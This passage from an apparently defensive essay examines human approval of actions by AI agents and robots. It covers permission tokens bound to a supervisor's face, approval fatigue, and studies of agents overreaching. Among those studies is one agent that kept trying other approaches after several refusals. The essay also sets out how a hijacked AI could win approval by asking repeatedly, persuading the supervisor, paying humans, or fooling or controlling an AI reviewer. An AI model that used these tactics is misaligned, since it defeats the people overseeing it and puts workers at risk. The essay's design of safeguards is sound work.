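Before acting, the agent presents the token to an identity service that holds the supervisor's enrolled face record. The service uses the record to remove the face from the token, which leaves the permission with an error wherever the two face readings differed. If they differed in fewer than about 14% of the bits, a decoder can usually repair the permission. A stranger's face leaves too many errors for the decoder to recover anything useful. A separate token service decrypts the repaired permission and gives the agent access.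 Both services keep records, which an investigator can combine to find out who authorised the action.

With permissions 1,024 bits long, the best version recognised the right person 96% of the time on one set of photographs and accepted no strangers. It recognised the right person 89% of the time on another set, using the same face-recognition model. The published rates for the first set are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 comparisons with strangers. If so, the system could still accept as many as about one stranger in 170, far more than a company would want for a pump room door.

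Benjamin and colleagues leave a more rigorous security analysis to later work. They consider attackers who alter a token, forge one or reuse it for another agent, but not an attacker who controls the computer the supervisor uses to approve the task. Such an attacker could show the supervisor one scope and attach her face to another. BIND is therefore better at recording who gave permission than at showing what they thought they were permitting. It would also need a trusted display.

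### How carefully people read requests

Breckenridge and colleagues do not try to determine whether a person "truly engages with approval requests or merely rubber-stamps them". The best recent evidence comes from AI agents that work on computers, because their users already receive permission requests many times a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

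The website Hyrax reports a more worrying result from a test by Anthropic, in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They missed most of the commands even when fresh, blocking about 17% early in a session, and fatigue reduced that to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because customers get more use out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. But other research also finds that people approve things they shouldn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request showed a command without explaining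 what it would do. All the reports are of things going wrong, so they can't show how often human review works.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions and spent roughly eight seconds on each decision.

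Another group first wrote general rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

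Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call. Even so, the result suggests that people don't automatically become more careful when they receive fewer requests.

A refusal may not stop a robot from trying again either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. A hijacked robot could do this deliberately. If the supervisor rejects a dangerous request 95% of the time and the robot asks in 20 different ways, there is a 64% chance that she will approve it at least once, assuming her decisions are independent. The door controller should therefore limit how often a robot can ask again, and the supervisor's device should display her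 earlier refusals.

### Persuading the approver

Even if the supervisor is alert, an AI hijacker could try to convince her that a dangerous request is a good idea.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, people discussed a British policy question for about 14 minutes. AI changed their views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an ordinary conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

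Most of the effect on opinions disappeared within five to ten months, but this would not help the supervisor, because the hijacker only needs her to agree until the door opens.

The experiments don't show that an AI could talk a trained supervisor into breaking a safety rule. The participants had little to lose by changing an opinion on policy or giving away a few pence, and they had volunteered to talk to strangers online. A supervisor who has been told to expect manipulation may be more resistant. But she may also talk to the company's AI all day and be used to following its advice.

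In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. When it was limited to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The trusted device should therefore show only a few fixed facts, such as the robot, the room, the task and the time, and leave no space for the AI to argue. The hijacker could still email the supervisor or imitate her manager on the phone, so a company could require her to check any unusual explanation with a colleague in person.

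### Hiring someone to do it

An AI agent that needs a physical task done can also try to pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as making deliveries and taking photographs, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that the agents find workers through a software interface and pay them in cryptocurrency when the job is done.

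It is unclear how much work people do through the site. According to the founder's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, it gained 500,000 users in two weeks, but these may include people who signed up out of curiosity. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke. A reporter who spent two days trying to work through it earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

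However, a hijacker might need only one or two people, and could also recruit them through ordinary job sites. The people hired may not know anything is wrong. The courier paid to press a delivery robot's button, for instance, might believe the usual worker was ill. The hijacker could also split a job so that one person delivers a package and another loads it onto a robot, with neither knowing what it is for.

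Signed approval protects against this better than a start button does, because a stranger can press a button but doesn't have the supervisor's device. If the stranger steals the device, a fingerprint requirement should usually keep it locked, although reader errors and copied fingerprints are a problem here as they are for smart guns. But a hijacker could offer the supervisor a bribe, which no device can detect. Even if an AI can't touch the device, that gives little protection if the AI can pay someone who can.

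### Fewer requests, two approvers and liability

Companies can give supervisors time to check each request by asking for approval less often. A supervisor who received 200 requests a day and spent eight seconds on each, about as long as Yan's participants did, would spend about 27 minutes on them. If signed missions covered the routine work and left only five unusual requests, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes. That would give her time to phone the pump room, look at the camera or ask why the robot needs to go in.

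Yan's experiment shows that controlling the number of requests isn't enough, so the company would also have to set firm rules in advance. A rule that no robot may enter a pump room while people are working there is more useful than a rule to ask each time. The robot's AI must not decide which requests are routine, or a hijacker will label the dangerous one as routine. AuthGuard-R takes the risk level from a signed policy that the AI can't change.

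Requests should describe the consequences of approving them. A supervisor can learn almost nothing from "Run inspection task 7731", but she can judge "Robot 12 will enter pump room 3 and will be able to reach the valves". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are difficult to undo. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject many plans simply because they want better ones, but they do seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to its steps. This is another reason to have supervisors sign whole missions.

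A second approver can help, much as the two-person rule does for nuclear weapons. AuthGuard-R can require approval from an operator and a supervisor for a restricted area, and from more people before a robot disables a safety interlock. Two people who each independently block 60% of bad requests would together block 84%, but if each blocked only 5%, as Anthropic's tired testers did, they would together block about 10%. Their mistakes may not be independent, because the same misleading request can fool both, and each may assume that the other has checked it. The second person should see the request separately and, if possible, get information from a different source.

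Another option is to make the approver personally liable. With a strong design, a supervisor can't easily claim that an AI signed for her, so liability gives her a reason to read what she approves. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such signatures as evidence that a company has followed rules on human oversight, but add that a signature is not evidence of "due attention". Holding her liable would be unfair if the company gave her 200 requests a day and complained whenever a robot had to wait. The company should share the liability, because it sets the workload. Penalties are also unlikely to deter a courier who doesn't know what the button does.

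The remaining option is to stop relying on the person to spot danger. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made automated review the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. The test figures supported this decision. If the human testers and the AI reviewer had made independent mistakes, using both would have caught about 90% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89% that the AI reviewer caught alone. But a hijacker who learned how to fool the reviewer could fool it at every site that used the same model, and a hijacker who controlled the reviewer could approve anything.

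A waterworks could avoid the second danger by letting the AI reviewer reject requests but still requiring the supervisor's signature on every request that passed. A hijacked reviewer could then block robots from entering the pump room but couldn't let one in.
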